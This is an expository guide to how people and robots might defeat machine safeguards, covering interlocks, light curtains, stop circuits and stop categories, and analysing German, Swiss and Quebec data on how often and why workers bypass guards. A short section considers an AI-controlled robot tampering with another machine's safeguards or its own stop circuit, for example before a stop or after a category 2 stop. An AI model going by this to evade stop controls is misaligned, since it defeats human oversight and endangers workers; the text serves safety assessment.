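# Physical defeat of machine safeguards by people and by robots

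## Safeguards, stop circuits and what it means to defeat them

A safeguard keeps people away from the parts of a machine that could crush, cut or strike them. Examples are the fence round a welding robot and the row of light beams across the opening where parts go in. Designers use safeguards for the hazards they cannot design away. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, ranks changes to the machine itself first, safeguards second and instructions to the user last. Safeguards also get in the way of work, and workers disable them. *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, from the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, gives an expert estimate that this happens on a quarter of all machines.

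A robot with usable hands could in principle do some of the same things, to another machine or to itself. Judging whether a site's safeguards would resist tampering by a person or a robot requires some knowledge of the parts involved, and an ordinary robot cell contains nearly all of them.

### A robot cell, and what happens when someone walks in

A robot arm that lifts castings off a conveyor and loads them into a milling machine can serve as an example. A steel fence surrounds the arm. The fence has one door, for maintenance staff, and one gap, where the conveyor comes through, with a light curtain across it. One red emergency stop button is beside the door and another is on the operator's panel. A large rotary switch, the disconnector, is on the electrical cabinet outside the fence.

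In the standards, a guard is a physical barrier, and the fence is a fixed guard because it does not open. It protects people by blocking their way, and the control system does not respond when someone walks up to it. Removing a panel does not stop the machine either, unless the designer has put a switch on that panel. A fixed guard is enough where nobody needs to go in during normal operation, according to *Functions and applications of protective devices*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Leuze. If people need access more than about once a week, the guards standard, ISO 14120, calls for a door with a safety switch or a device such as a light curtain.

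The door is a movable guard, and it needs an interlock. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the third edition of the interlock standard ISO 14119, defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard is not closed. If a maintenance worker opens the door while the arm is moving, the interlock triggers a stop command, and the arm cannot start again until the door is shut. If the arm takes a long time to slow down, the designer can add a lock that holds the door closed until the danger has passed. After the door is shut, somebody normally has to press a reset button to confirm that the space behind the safeguard is empty before the arm can restart.

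The light curtain is a protective device, meaning a safeguard that is not a barrier. Laser scanners, pressure mats and two-hand controls are also protective devices. When a person walks through the gap, they break the beams and the arm stops. Because the curtain does not hold the person back, it has to stand far enough from the arm to allow for its own reaction time plus the time the arm needs to stop, as DGUV explains in the 2025 edition of the handbook. It also cannot stop a casting that flies out of the gripper. Castings have to pass through the beams all day, so the safety controls switch the curtain off briefly each time one comes through, which engineers call muting.

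Neither the emergency stop nor the disconnector reacts to a person walking in. An emergency stop is a control that someone must operate by hand to halt a machine in an emergency. Hauke and colleagues class it as a complementary measure rather than a safeguard, and say it should work above all when guards and protective devices have failed or been defeated.

The disconnector isolates the cell from its electrical supply. Maintenance workers switch it off and lock it before they reach into the arm, a routine known in American workplaces as lockout/tagout. Two accidents in OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors from the US workplace safety agency, show how a stationary robot can move if its supply has not been isolated. In one, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck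 the colleague's hand. In the other, a service worker wiped a dirty reflector on a light sensor with the robot still in automatic mode. Once clean, the sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the arm hit the worker. Some energy remains in springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders even when the disconnector is open.

Some robots work without a fence. In its manual, OSHA describes applications in which the robot slows and then stops as a person approaches, and others that keep the force of a collision too low to injure. Part of the protection comes from sensors and software settings inside the robot, which nobody can check just by looking at it. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to find out whether the settings have changed since the last inspection.

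### From the button to the motor

When someone outside the fence sees a colleague in trouble and presses the red emergency stop button, the signal travels along the stop circuit. Engineers draw this circuit as three blocks: a sensor, some logic and an actuator.

The button is the sensor, and its contacts are normally closed, meaning that they touch while nobody is pressing it and a small current flows through them to the safety controller. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and stops the current, and this loss of current is the stop signal. Many faults, such as a broken wire, therefore have the same effect as pressing the button. Safety switches can also have direct opening action, which ISO defines as the moving part of the switch pushing the contacts apart through rigid pieces, without relying on a spring. This should separate the contacts even if they have stuck together.

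A button for this duty usually has two such contacts, each wired separately to the safety controller to form two channels. If one contact jams, the other still carries the stop. Two channels don't protect against a common cause, meaning a single cause that disables both. DGUV gives dirt, overheating and short circuits as examples. Designers must score at least 65 out of 100 points on a list of countermeasures before they may count on the second channel. A person who deliberately disables both channels is also a common cause, but designers thinking about accidental causes such as dirt and heat will not have had this in mind.

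The logic is the safety controller, which is built and rated to carry out safety functions. It monitors both channels and switches off its outputs if either one opens. A separate computer runs the arm's task, and in newer robots this may be an AI controller, an AI system that decides what the robot does. The DGUV handbook lists keeping safety functions separate from all other functions as a well-tried principle, on the grounds that it leaves fewer chances of error. If the separation is real, it also prevents any motion command, including one from an AI controller, from restoring power to the motors after a stop.

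The last block can be a contactor, a heavy relay that connects the motor to the mains. DGUV draws the boundary of the safety-related parts there, with the motor and its cable outside. The last block can instead be safe torque off, a function in the motor's drive electronics that keeps the motor from receiving any energy that could make it turn. *Definitions*, by the drive maker Schneider Electric, adds that safe torque off needs no external contactors and no interruption of the supply voltage, and that the motor coasts to rest. An arm's motors produce no torque in this state, so the arm may need a mechanical brake to keep it from sagging, but the cabinet behind it stays live until someone opens the disconnector.

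On a large installation the chain branches. Hauke and colleagues analyse a machine with twenty emergency stop buttons and fifty drives, where any button halts everything. For the reliability calculation, they treat each button as a separate safety function, assuming that a user presses only one at a time, and count only the drives that endanger a person at the most dangerous spot. This is sensible for breakdowns, but it means that the calculated figure for "the emergency stop" covers one button and a handful of drives. An assessor who wants to know what happens if one button is out of action has to look at where the other nineteen are.

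Cutting the power immediately is not always the best way to stop something heavy. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

| Stop category | What happens | Motor power afterwards | Allowed for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once; they coast or a brake halts them | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
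| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and hold it still | On | No |

The last column follows *Stop categories*, a summary by the drive manufacturer Lenze. In category 1, the drive may monitor the slowdown and cut the power at standstill, or cut it after a fixed delay. Category 2 is common where people and robots share a space, because work can resume without a restart button once the sensors detect that the area is empty. After a category 2 stop, however, the arm still has full power, and only the monitoring holds it in place.

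The stop category at a given site depends partly on configuration. According to an ABB manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the robot controller has separate inputs for emergency stops and for protective stops, which are triggered by a safeguard, and either kind can be category 0 or 1. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013) notes that category 0 and 1 stops must work in every operating mode and that a stop must take priority over a start.

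ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, assigns each safety function a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level a means an average probability of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per hour, and level e means one between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. These probabilities cover only the failure of parts, so a door interlock can still be rated e after someone has bypassed it.

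### What counts as defeat

In 2003 the German accident insurers began a study of disabled safeguards in metalworking firms. The report by HVBG, the insurers' federation at the time, is available from DGUV. It defines defeat (*Manipulation* in German) as making safeguards ineffective, with the result that someone uses a machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protective measures. The means do not matter, and all manual interventions that the work requires are considered.

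ISO defines defeat more narrowly, as "reasonably foreseeable action", by hand or with readily available objects, that makes interlocking devices inoperative or bypasses them. Readily available objects include everyday items, ordinary hand tools, and spare keys or actuators that nobody keeps under control. These limits suit a standard that must specify how much resistance is enough, since no designer can be expected to prevent every kind of defeat. They draw on the broader concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

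At a site with capable robots, the HVBG definition of defeat is better than ISO's narrower one for judging what could go wrong. A robot might use a tool that no worker carries or more force than a worker has, and it might tamper with the light curtain or the stop circuit instead of the door switch. These actions are not necessarily defeat in ISO's sense, but they all are under the HVBG wording if the machine then runs without its protection.

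A safeguard can also fail unintentionally. The failure may be random, such as a worn contact, or systematic, such as a software error present since the design stage. The remedies are better parts, a second channel, self-tests and more careful development. Defeat, however, can leave every component working. A defeated door switch can work as designed and still signal that the door is closed when it is open, so a diagnostic display that shows no faults is weak evidence against tampering.

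A trained worker who goes inside the fence to program the arm with the power on is not defeating a safeguard either, because the designer has provided a manual mode for this, with different protection in place of the usual kind. Under OSHA's conditions, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the worker holds a three-position switch, called an enabling device, in its middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing harder, as a frightened person might. Muting is legitimate for a similar reason, because the safety controls themselves determine when the curtain is off. The worker programming the arm would be defeating a safeguard if they ran it at full speed with the door open and the interlock bypassed.

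Sabotage is defeat intended to cause harm or to keep a machine from being stopped. The HVBG definition of defeat does not depend on motive, so it includes sabotage. The distinction matters because the evidence on defeat comes overwhelmingly from people who wanted to get on with their work. Someone who bypasses a door switch to clear jams faster has no reason to disable the emergency stop and may be glad to have it, whereas a saboteur would disable it first.

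### Whose hands, and whose safeguard

An assessor first has to judge the familiar case, in which a person defeats a machine's safeguard. Surveys and accident reports provide evidence about such cases.

In the second case, a robot defeats the safeguard of a machine or of another robot. A mobile robot that has an arm and travels between workstations operates outside the fence of the milling cell, on the same side as the door switch, the emergency stop and the electrical cabinet. It has its own power supply and stop circuit, so stopping the cell does not stop the robot that is interfering with it. People at the site may need to identify and stop both machines.

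The third case is a robot that defeats its own safeguard. A fixed arm can tamper only with what is within its reach, which the designer can measure, but a mobile robot carries much of its stop circuit in its own body. After a category 0 or category 1 stop, the robot has no motor power to tamper with anything, so it would have to act before anyone pressed the button. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so it does not rule out tampering afterwards.

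Assessors must answer the same questions in the same order for each case, because the early answers give a starting estimate that the later ones correct.

1. How often do people defeat safeguards like these, and for what reasons?
2. How easily could someone defeat each guard and interlock at this particular site?
3. If a sensor is blocked or a wire cut, does the machine stop or does it keep running?
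4. Did the standards behind the design assume careless users only, or hostile ones as well?
5. Do the robots on site have the manual skill to do what a worker with ordinary tools can do?
6. How much does the human rate of defeat say about robots, which do not get impatient with a slow door but may have other reasons to act?
7. Can a person still reach a working stop if a robot stands in the way?
8. Which further protection is worth adding, and how would the site test it?

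## Estimating how often workers defeat safeguards

The main evidence on how often workers defeat safeguards comes from two German surveys. In 2004, people who knew the metalworking industry estimated that nearly 37% of its safeguards were defeated permanently or temporarily. Between 2020 and 2022, a second group, from all industries, estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard. Both figures are averages of opinions, and they aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of safeguards and the second a share of machines. If every machine had three safeguards, each defeated independently, 37% of safeguards would correspond to 75% of machines, and 27% of machines would correspond to 10% of safeguards.

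### What safety experts believe

The first survey was part of the HVBG study of metalworking firms. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes two questionnaires, a general one for expert opinion on the scale of the problem and a special one for individual cases found in plants. The team considered inspecting every firm instead but decided against it. The metalworking insurers alone had about 133,000 member firms, according to the full report on DGUV's website, and inspectors would have needed each firm's cooperation to see its machines in their everyday state.

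The general questionnaire was short enough to fill in during a training course, and most of the 940 completed forms came from the insurers' training centres. About 65% of respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety professionals, and the rest were course participants from production or management. Respondents estimated what percentage of safeguards on machines were permanently defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. In the annex published by DGUV, the average estimates are 14.11% for permanent defeat and 22.72% for temporary defeat, or nearly 37% combined. The combined figure was 32% among company safety professionals and 38% among inspectors.

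The respondents' estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.54 percentage points for permanent defeat and 19.97 for temporary defeat. Since nobody can answer less than zero, a standard deviation as large as the average means that some very high answers pulled the average up, and the typical respondent probably gave a lower figure. The standard errors are small, at 0.48 and 0.66 points, but they only show how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. If most respondents overestimate, a larger survey will produce the same overestimate with a smaller standard error.

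The sum of the two averages, 37%, also overstates the share of safeguards defeated at any one time. The form gave no period for "temporarily", so a respondent could count a door switch that someone bypasses for ten minutes a month. Even if the opinions were exactly right, a visitor on a random day would find only the 14% of safeguards that are permanently defeated, plus whichever of the other 23% were defeated at that moment.

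Later accounts present the figure as firmer than it is. HVBG's own press release, on DGUV's website, applied "at least 37%" to all stationary industrial machines, which changes the unit from safeguards to machines and extends the result beyond metalworking. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), written by one of the study's authors, keeps the unit but presents the percentage as something the study had shown. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) is more cautious and describes the aim of the work as a "rough estimate".

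IFA, the insurers' research institute, ran the second survey. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls the HVBG study the only systematic investigation up to that time and explains that IFA wanted a current estimate that was not limited to one industry. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the results. IFA advertised the survey at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media, and kept it to 16 questions that took less than five minutes to answer. It received 839 responses, just under 70% of them from safety professionals who worked for companies or advised them from outside.

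Respondents reported the percentage of machines with defeated safeguards in the companies they looked after. On average, safeguards were permanently defeated on 10% of machines and temporarily defeated on 17.2%, for a total of 27.2%. The results differed considerably between industries and between small and large firms.

| Respondents from | Machines with a safeguard defeated permanently or temporarily |
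|---|---|
| All sectors and sizes | 27.2% |
| Wood and metal | 39.6% |
| Energy, textiles, electrical and media products | 23.6% |
| Raw materials and chemicals | 22.4% |
| Firms with 1 to 49 employees | 37.1% |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 23.1% |

Because recruitment was open, it is impossible to say whom the 839 respondents represent. People who have struggled with defeated door switches for years have more reason to click on an advertisement about them than people who have never seen one, which would raise the average. Concealment would lower it, because safety staff cannot report what operators hide from them. Nothing in the survey shows which effect is larger. The survey also weights all respondents equally, so the adviser to a workshop with eight machines counts as much as the safety manager of a plant with 800.

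The figures for firm size need particular caution because they contradict each other. Only 14% of respondents, or about 117 people, worked in or for firms with fewer than 50 employees. Yet according to DGUV, everyone who considered defeat acceptable, at least in exceptional circumstances, came from these firms, and this group made up 18.6% of all respondents. The difference between small and large firms may well be real, since small firms also pay less attention to defeat when they buy machines, but this part of the analysis evidently contains a mistake.

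In the IFA survey, 57.3% of respondents thought that workers were defeating safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, 18.5% thought the number had risen, and 24.2% saw no change. These answers rely on memory, and about one respondent in ten had less than five years' professional experience.

The two surveys do not show whether workers defeat safeguards less often than they did in 2004. The closest comparison is between 37% of safeguards in metalworking in 2004 and 39.6% of machines in wood and metal in the later survey. If each machine has three safeguards and workers defeat each one independently of the others, 39.6% of machines corresponds to only about 15% of safeguards, so the rate would have fallen by more than half. If workers who defeat one safeguard on a machine always defeat the others too, the two percentages measure the same thing and the rate has not fallen. Respondents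 may also have given much the same rough figure in both surveys without thinking hard about the unit, and the press release seems similarly careless about it.

### What inspectors found on the shop floor

The HVBG study used a special questionnaire to record actual cases. Inspectors on routine visits filled it in when they discovered a defeated safeguard or an employee openly pointed one out, and they described the machine, the safeguard and the circumstances in detail. The team received 202 completed questionnaires.

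The inspectors' forms give better evidence than opinions do that people defeat safeguards on ordinary, fairly modern machines. Some 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets European requirements. But the forms cannot provide a rate of defeat, because they cover only machines on which someone had defeated a safeguard. To calculate a rate, the inspectors would also have had to record every machine they checked and found intact.

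The 202 cases are not a random sample of defeats either. According to the report, inspectors notice a visible defeat more easily than one in software. They completed only about 31% of the forms on the spot and the rest afterwards. Because the firms remained anonymous, the team could not compare them with the membership as a whole. The team assumed that the sample was representative because the forms had gone out at random within the participating inspection services.

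Only five of the 202 forms concern a robot or robot installation, compared with 51 for machining centres and 33 for computer-controlled lathes. This may be because safeguards on robot cells are harder to defeat, because workers have less reason to enter the cells, or because metalworking firms had few of them in 2004. Anyone who uses these forms to estimate a defeat rate for a robot cell is therefore relying mostly on data from machine tools.

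According to the forms, workers who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, had not restored it for automatic operation in 69% of cases. Many defeats that begin as temporary evidently stay in place. The true proportion is probably lower than 69%, because an inspector is much more likely to come across a defeat that lasts for months than one that lasts for ten minutes.

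Suva, the Swiss accident insurer, used a third unit, the company. It surveyed 300 companies and found defeated protective devices in half of them, according to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), a study of a tool for estimating the likelihood of defeat. This share is not directly comparable with the German figures, because a company needs only one defeated device to count. If every company had 20 machines and workers defeated safeguards on each machine independently, a rate of 3.4% of machines would be enough to affect half the companies. The Swiss result is therefore compatible with a rate well below the German 10% for permanent defeat, or with a higher one if the defeats are concentrated in certain companies. Without the size of the companies and Suva's way of detecting defeat, the survey shows little more than that affected companies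 are common.

### What accident records add

Accident investigators examine the machine and usually establish whether its safeguards were working, so their reports depend less on opinion. However, these reports cover only machines that have hurt someone.

The clearest figure comes from Quebec. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* (Chinniah, 2015) analysed 106 public reports by the province's workplace safety regulator on manufacturing and processing accidents between 1990 and 2011, of which 75 were fatal and 31 caused serious injury. A later review, *Exploring Safety of Machineries and Training* (2024), reports that more than 13% of these accidents, or about 14, were connected with removing guards or circumventing safety mechanisms. With so few cases, the margin of error from chance alone runs from about 8% to 21%. The reports also cover only a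 small selection of severe cases, since the regulator counted 3,552 workers injured in machine accidents in 2010 alone. *Analysis of 139 serious and fatal machine accidents occurring in Quebec* (Giraud, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) continued the work with accidents from 2011 to 2015.

French data suggest a similar share. Chinniah summarises Charpentier's study of 457 accidents with automated equipment over 20 years, taken from a national database. Guards or protective devices were present in 45% of the accidents, and bypassed guards accounted for 30% of the reasons these accidents happened despite the safeguards. If that 30% applies to the whole 45%, defeat played a part in 13% to 14% of all the accidents. The equipment had no safeguards in another 32% of the accidents. Reviews of accidents in Sweden and Britain also list defeat among the causes, but Chinniah gives no percentage for either.

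German experts in the HVBG survey gave a higher average estimate, that defeated safeguards caused 24.78% of accidents at machines, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average. The insurers' statistics could not confirm this, because they had no code for defeated safeguards. They recorded 676,690 non-fatal and 385 fatal machine accidents from 1996 to 2000. In about 60% of these accidents, the machine was moving as it should, rather than breaking, slipping or tipping over. That group would include accidents in which a worker reached past a defeated guard, but also accidents on machines that never had a guard.

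The number of accidents per year is even less certain. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), a leaflet for manufacturers and users, gives a figure of several thousand accidents a year on machines with defeated safeguards, inferred from the experts' estimate of "a good quarter". *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, 2011), a set of slides by one of the HVBG authors, gives 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in Germany for 2008, without a derivation. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes a similar figure of about 10,000 injuries a year to the IFA survey, but the survey's published results don't include it.

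Simple multiplication does not reproduce Apfeld's figure either. A quarter of the accidents recorded for 1996 to 2000 would be about 34,000 a year if the total covers five years, or 42,000 if it covers four, as the HVBG report describes it. Machine accidents may have become rarer by 2008, or Apfeld may have counted only certain kinds. Several thousand a year is plausible as an order of magnitude, but none of these figures is precise enough to calculate with.

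The experts' accident share can still serve as a check on their defeat rate. Suppose that a fraction *q* of running machines have a defeated safeguard, and that such a machine is *r* times as likely to injure someone as an intact one. The machines with defeated safeguards then account for this share of accidents:

*qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 27.2%, as in the IFA survey, and the share is 25%, *r* is 0.9. Machines with defeated safeguards would then be slightly safer than the others, which is hard to believe. If *q* is 10%, the figure for permanent defeat alone, *r* is 3. Temporary defeats probably take up only a small part of a machine's running time, so 10% is probably closer to what a worker is exposed to on an average day. The experts could also have overestimated the number of defeats or underestimated the number of accidents. The calculation does not show which explanation is right,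 but it is a reason not to treat 27% as the proportion of machines unprotected at any given moment.

### From safeguards to machines and sites

An assessor may need a defeat rate for one door, one machine or a whole site. To convert between these rates, the assessor also needs to know how many safeguards each machine has and whether defeats tend to occur together.

Take a machine with three safeguards, and suppose that workers defeat each one with probability 0.37, regardless of what happens to the others. All three are intact with probability 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.25. The other 75% of such machines have at least one defeated safeguard. In general, if a machine has *k* safeguards and the rate per safeguard is *p*, the rate per machine is

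*m* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Reversing the calculation gives the rate per safeguard from the rate per machine. If each machine has three safeguards and 27.2% of machines have at least one defeated, then 72.8% have none defeated. The cube root of 0.728 is 0.90, so about 10% of safeguards are defeated.

| Safeguards per machine | Machines affected, if workers defeat 37% of safeguards | Safeguards defeated, if 27.2% of machines are affected |
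|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | 75% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 6% |

Few people who know factories would accept that three quarters of metalworking machines have a defeated safeguard, let alone nine tenths. Therefore, either the 37% is too high or the defeats of safeguards on the same machine are not independent. Independence is certainly doubtful, since a worker who has bypassed a machine's front door because it slows down the job has the same reason to bypass the rear door. In the extreme case, in which workers defeat all the safeguards on a machine or none, only 37% of machines would have a defeated safeguard.

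The 202 forms from the HVBG study are weak evidence of this. Inspectors ticked 279 safeguards on them, or 1.4 per machine. If each machine had three safeguards and workers had a 10% chance of defeating each one, independently of the others, machines with at least one defeated safeguard would average 1.1. But the form had separate boxes for a guard and for the switch that monitors it, so one bypassed door could produce two ticks, and this double counting could explain the whole difference.

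The same reasoning applies to a site with 20 machines, each with a 10% chance of having a permanently defeated safeguard. If the machines are independent, the chance that all 20 safeguards are intact is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance of at least one permanent defeat is 88%. The expected number of affected machines is two. Finding none is therefore informative, because an assessor should see that at only about one such site in eight.

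Clustering can considerably change the chance that a site has at least one permanently defeated safeguard, even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose that half of all sites are strict and have no defeated safeguards, while the other half are lax and have them on 20% of machines, for an average of 10%. A lax site with 20 machines has a 99% chance of at least one permanent defeat, but a 20-machine site picked at random has only about a 49% chance. If instead 10% of sites had defeated safeguards on all 20 machines and the rest had none, the chance for a random site would fall to 10%.

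Real sites are not divided this neatly, but the IFA survey shows that they differ. Where respondents reported that superiors did not tolerate defeat, an average of 5.7% of machines had permanently defeated safeguards, compared with 10.9% where superiors did. For 20 independent machines, these rates give a 69% and a 90% chance of at least one permanent defeat. An assessor should therefore find out early what kind of site it is. One defeated door switch should also raise the estimate for every other machine under the same management, and several intact machines should lower it.

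### A starting estimate and a site's own rate

A factory with no data of its own can reasonably start by estimating that 10% of its machines have a permanently defeated safeguard, with a range from 5% to 15%. The lower end is close to the IFA figure for firms whose managers do not tolerate defeat. The upper end is the rate in the wood and metal industries if permanent defeat there exceeds the average by as much as total defeat does. It is also close to the 14% from the HVBG survey, assuming that a machine with one defeated safeguard tends to have its others defeated too.

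A range of 20% to 40% of machines covers every group in the table of IFA results for defeat at any time, including temporary defeat. A large chemical plant belongs near the bottom of that range and a small metal workshop near the top. The 37% from the HVBG study should not be used for machines.

The range for a single safeguard is wider because it also depends on whether workers defeat a machine's safeguards independently or together. If a machine has three safeguards, a 5% to 15% rate of permanent defeat per machine corresponds to about 2% to 5% per safeguard if workers defeat each one independently, and to 5% to 15% if they defeat all or none. An assessor could reasonably start at 5% or a little more for the door of the milling cell, since workers defeat movable guards more often than light curtains. These ranges rest on opinions, so the true rate at a given site may lie outside them.

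Employers can fairly easily replace such estimates with a count. A site with 20 machines has perhaps 60 safeguards, and one person can test them all in a few days. To calculate the proportion defeated, the tester first lists every safeguard on every machine, including those that nobody suspects have been defeated. The tester then checks whether each one works, with the machine in a state where the test endangers nobody. For an interlocked door, this means opening it and confirming that the machine stops or cannot start, not just looking at the switch or the diagnostic display.

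In the HVBG forms, respondents thought that workers could quickly undo 90% of the defeats, so an announced inspection could miss most of them. Checks should therefore be unannounced and take place on different shifts. Some should coincide with setting up and clearing faults, when temporary defeats are most likely. DGUV's leaflet recommends regular spot checks and repeated inspections over the long term. It also advises managers who find a defeated safeguard to restore it at once and look for the cause without assigning blame. Avoiding blame also keeps the data more reliable, because workers who expect punishment will hide the next defeat more carefully.

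If time is short, the checks can begin where defeat is most likely. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial in which five safety practitioners rated 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec plants for incentives to bypass safeguards. The resulting probability levels gave them an order of priority. However, workers had already bypassed the safeguards on these machines, so the trial shows that the tool is usable but not that it predicts defeat. Checking only machines that look suspicious will also overestimate the site's rate of defeat. To find defeated safeguards quickly and still estimate that rate, an assessor should check the suspicious machines first, then a random selection of the others, and keep the two sets of results separate.

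A machine's controls can help count defeats. KANBrief recommends plausibility tests in the controls, which check for inconsistent signals. If a lathe has received new workpieces all morning but its door switch has not registered an opening, someone should inspect the machine. Such a test runs on every shift, so it can detect temporary defeats that a monthly plant inspection would miss.

A small count leaves the site's usual rate uncertain. If the tester finds 6 defeated safeguards out of 60, the rate that day is exactly 10%, but the 95% interval for the usual rate is about 5% to 20%, and wider if several of the defeats are on the same machine. It therefore makes sense to combine the count with the starting estimate. One simple way is to treat the survey evidence as if it were a small number of machines already inspected, for instance ten machines of which one had a permanent defeat. How much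 weight to give the survey evidence is a matter of judgement, but it should be low because the evidence consists of opinions.

If the site then checks its 20 machines and finds no permanent defeats, the combined estimate is 1 in 30, or about 3%. If it finds five, the estimate is 6 in 30, or 20%. After three such rounds on different shifts, the site's own 60 observations far outweigh the ten borrowed ones, although rechecking a machine adds less information than checking a new one. A defeat should stay in the record after the site corrects it, because the estimate measures how often workers there defeat safeguards, and a repair changes that only if it also removes their reason for the defeat.

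## Finding out why workers defeat a safeguard

Somebody has to find out why workers defeat a safeguard before a repair can remove the reason. In January 2013 an engineer at the Swan Mill Paper Company in England injured his fingers after defeating an interlocked door to get a better look at a wrapping fault. Controls Drives Automation's *Bypassed interlock leads to prosecution* (2015) reports that at least three members of the maintenance team had keys for bypassing interlocks. The company knew that its engineers used such keys to diagnose faults, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, prosecuted it. An investigation that stopped at the engineer's mistake would have left the keys in circulation and the next wrapping fault just as hard to see.

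In *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, a checklist from the German accident insurers, Otto (2019) says that assigning blame rarely helps in finding the cause. Otto also says that people defeat a device only if it gets in the way of operating the machine. That is a sensible first assumption about ordinary defeat, but it leaves out sabotage, which a worker is unlikely to admit to a visiting inspector. An assessor can start by watching somebody do the task with the safeguard working and asking what gets in the way. The assessor can ask afterwards who decided to defeat the safeguard and who knew about it.

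### What workers gain

Both questionnaires in the HVBG study of metalworking firms covered the reasons for defeating safeguards. In the general one, which collected opinions, 43% of the reasons concerned time, according to the report on DGUV's website: saving time (22%), pressure of time or performance (14%) and higher output (7%). Convenience accounted for about 15%, and ignorance or underestimation of the danger for only about 11%.

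Visibility featured more strongly in the forms that inspectors filled in for actual defeats. Respondents rated how much the safeguard hindered the work, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). Restricted view scored 2.6, ahead of limits on what the machine could be used for (2.06) and a slower pace (2.01). When the inspectors asked operators what they gained from the defeat, about a quarter named faster work or higher output. The share who named a better view of the process is similar in two places in the report but 12% in another, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, an assessor who speaks only to people away from the machine will probably hear too little about visibility compared with time.

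The reasons also depend on the task. In the later IFA survey, DGUV asked during which tasks workers most often defeat safeguards. Respondents, who could name several, most often chose troubleshooting and fault clearance (63.3%), set-up and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In all of these, someone usually has to watch the machine move or position something precisely. The HVBG respondents had named much the same tasks almost two decades earlier, with 45% for clearing faults at the machine and 40% for set-up.

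British research on computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal under program control, had similar findings. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* lists setting, proving (trying out a new program), swarf removal (clearing metal waste) and deburring (removing sharp edges from the finished part) as common occasions for defeat. Managers, supervisors and operatives all regarded defeat as normal, so a newcomer in such a workshop might not see it as a decision. The study was small, and HSE warns that the results may not apply to the whole British engineering industry.

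HSE groups the influences on operatives as predisposing, enabling and reinforcing. In behavioural research, these terms mean what people believe beforehand, what makes the act possible and what happens to them afterwards. A machinist may believe that the door is unnecessary, keep a key in the toolbox and finish early by using it. Taking away the key would not change the machinist's belief or the benefit of finishing early.

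### Machines with no safe way to do the job

Some workers can't do what their employer asks while the safeguard is working. Of the 202 machines in the HVBG forms, 100 had a safeguard that workers defeated for automatic mode, and 60 of these offered no safe way to make the manual interventions the work required. Workers defeated safeguards for special modes, such as set-up, on 82 machines, and 63 of these offered no safe way to work in those modes. The groups may overlap, because workers often defeated a safeguard for several modes.

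These counts conflict with an earlier chapter of the same report, which puts the share of machines without a safe solution at about 30% to 40%. The higher figures are broken down by machine type and are easier to trace, but an assessor should not treat 60% or 77% as precise. Even at the lower range, blaming the operator would be wrong in a large minority of cases. The manufacturer may be at fault instead, since KANBrief notes that a machine without safe solutions for all necessary operating modes violates the EU Machinery Directive.

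On CNC lathes, for example, operators sometimes polish a part with emery while it turns. The lathe may turn too slowly for this in set-up mode, so they do it in automatic mode with the safeguard defeated. A manager who looks only at the list of operating modes will see a set-up mode and conclude that the operator had a safe alternative.

When inspectors asked operators about the benefits of defeating the safeguard, only about 9% described it as necessary for the work. This seems low compared with the 60 and 63 machines without a safe solution. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, because people asked about benefits will talk about speed or a better view. "Can you do this job with the door shut?" is a better question for finding a missing operating mode.

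Workers also defeated safeguards on the 40 machines that did have a safe way to intervene in automatic mode. Twelve of these were CNC lathes and milling machines, and the reason given for seven of them was that the safeguard slowed the work. For five of the eight machining centres, the reason was that it restricted the view. The study team doubted this, because coolant and flying chips obscure the workpiece in a machining centre even when the door is open. The operators may have wanted to see something else, or they may have given the inspector an acceptable answer. Assessors should check a stated reason against the task itself, for example by placing a camera inside the machine to see what an open door would reveal.

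### What a jam costs

Time savings are easier to check than most other motives. Suppose castings jam 15 times a shift in the milling cell, and the interlocked door adds 90 seconds to each jam because the operator has to wait for the arm to stop, then open the door, close it, press reset and restart the program. The door delays work by 15 × 90 = 1,350 seconds, or 22.5 minutes, per shift.

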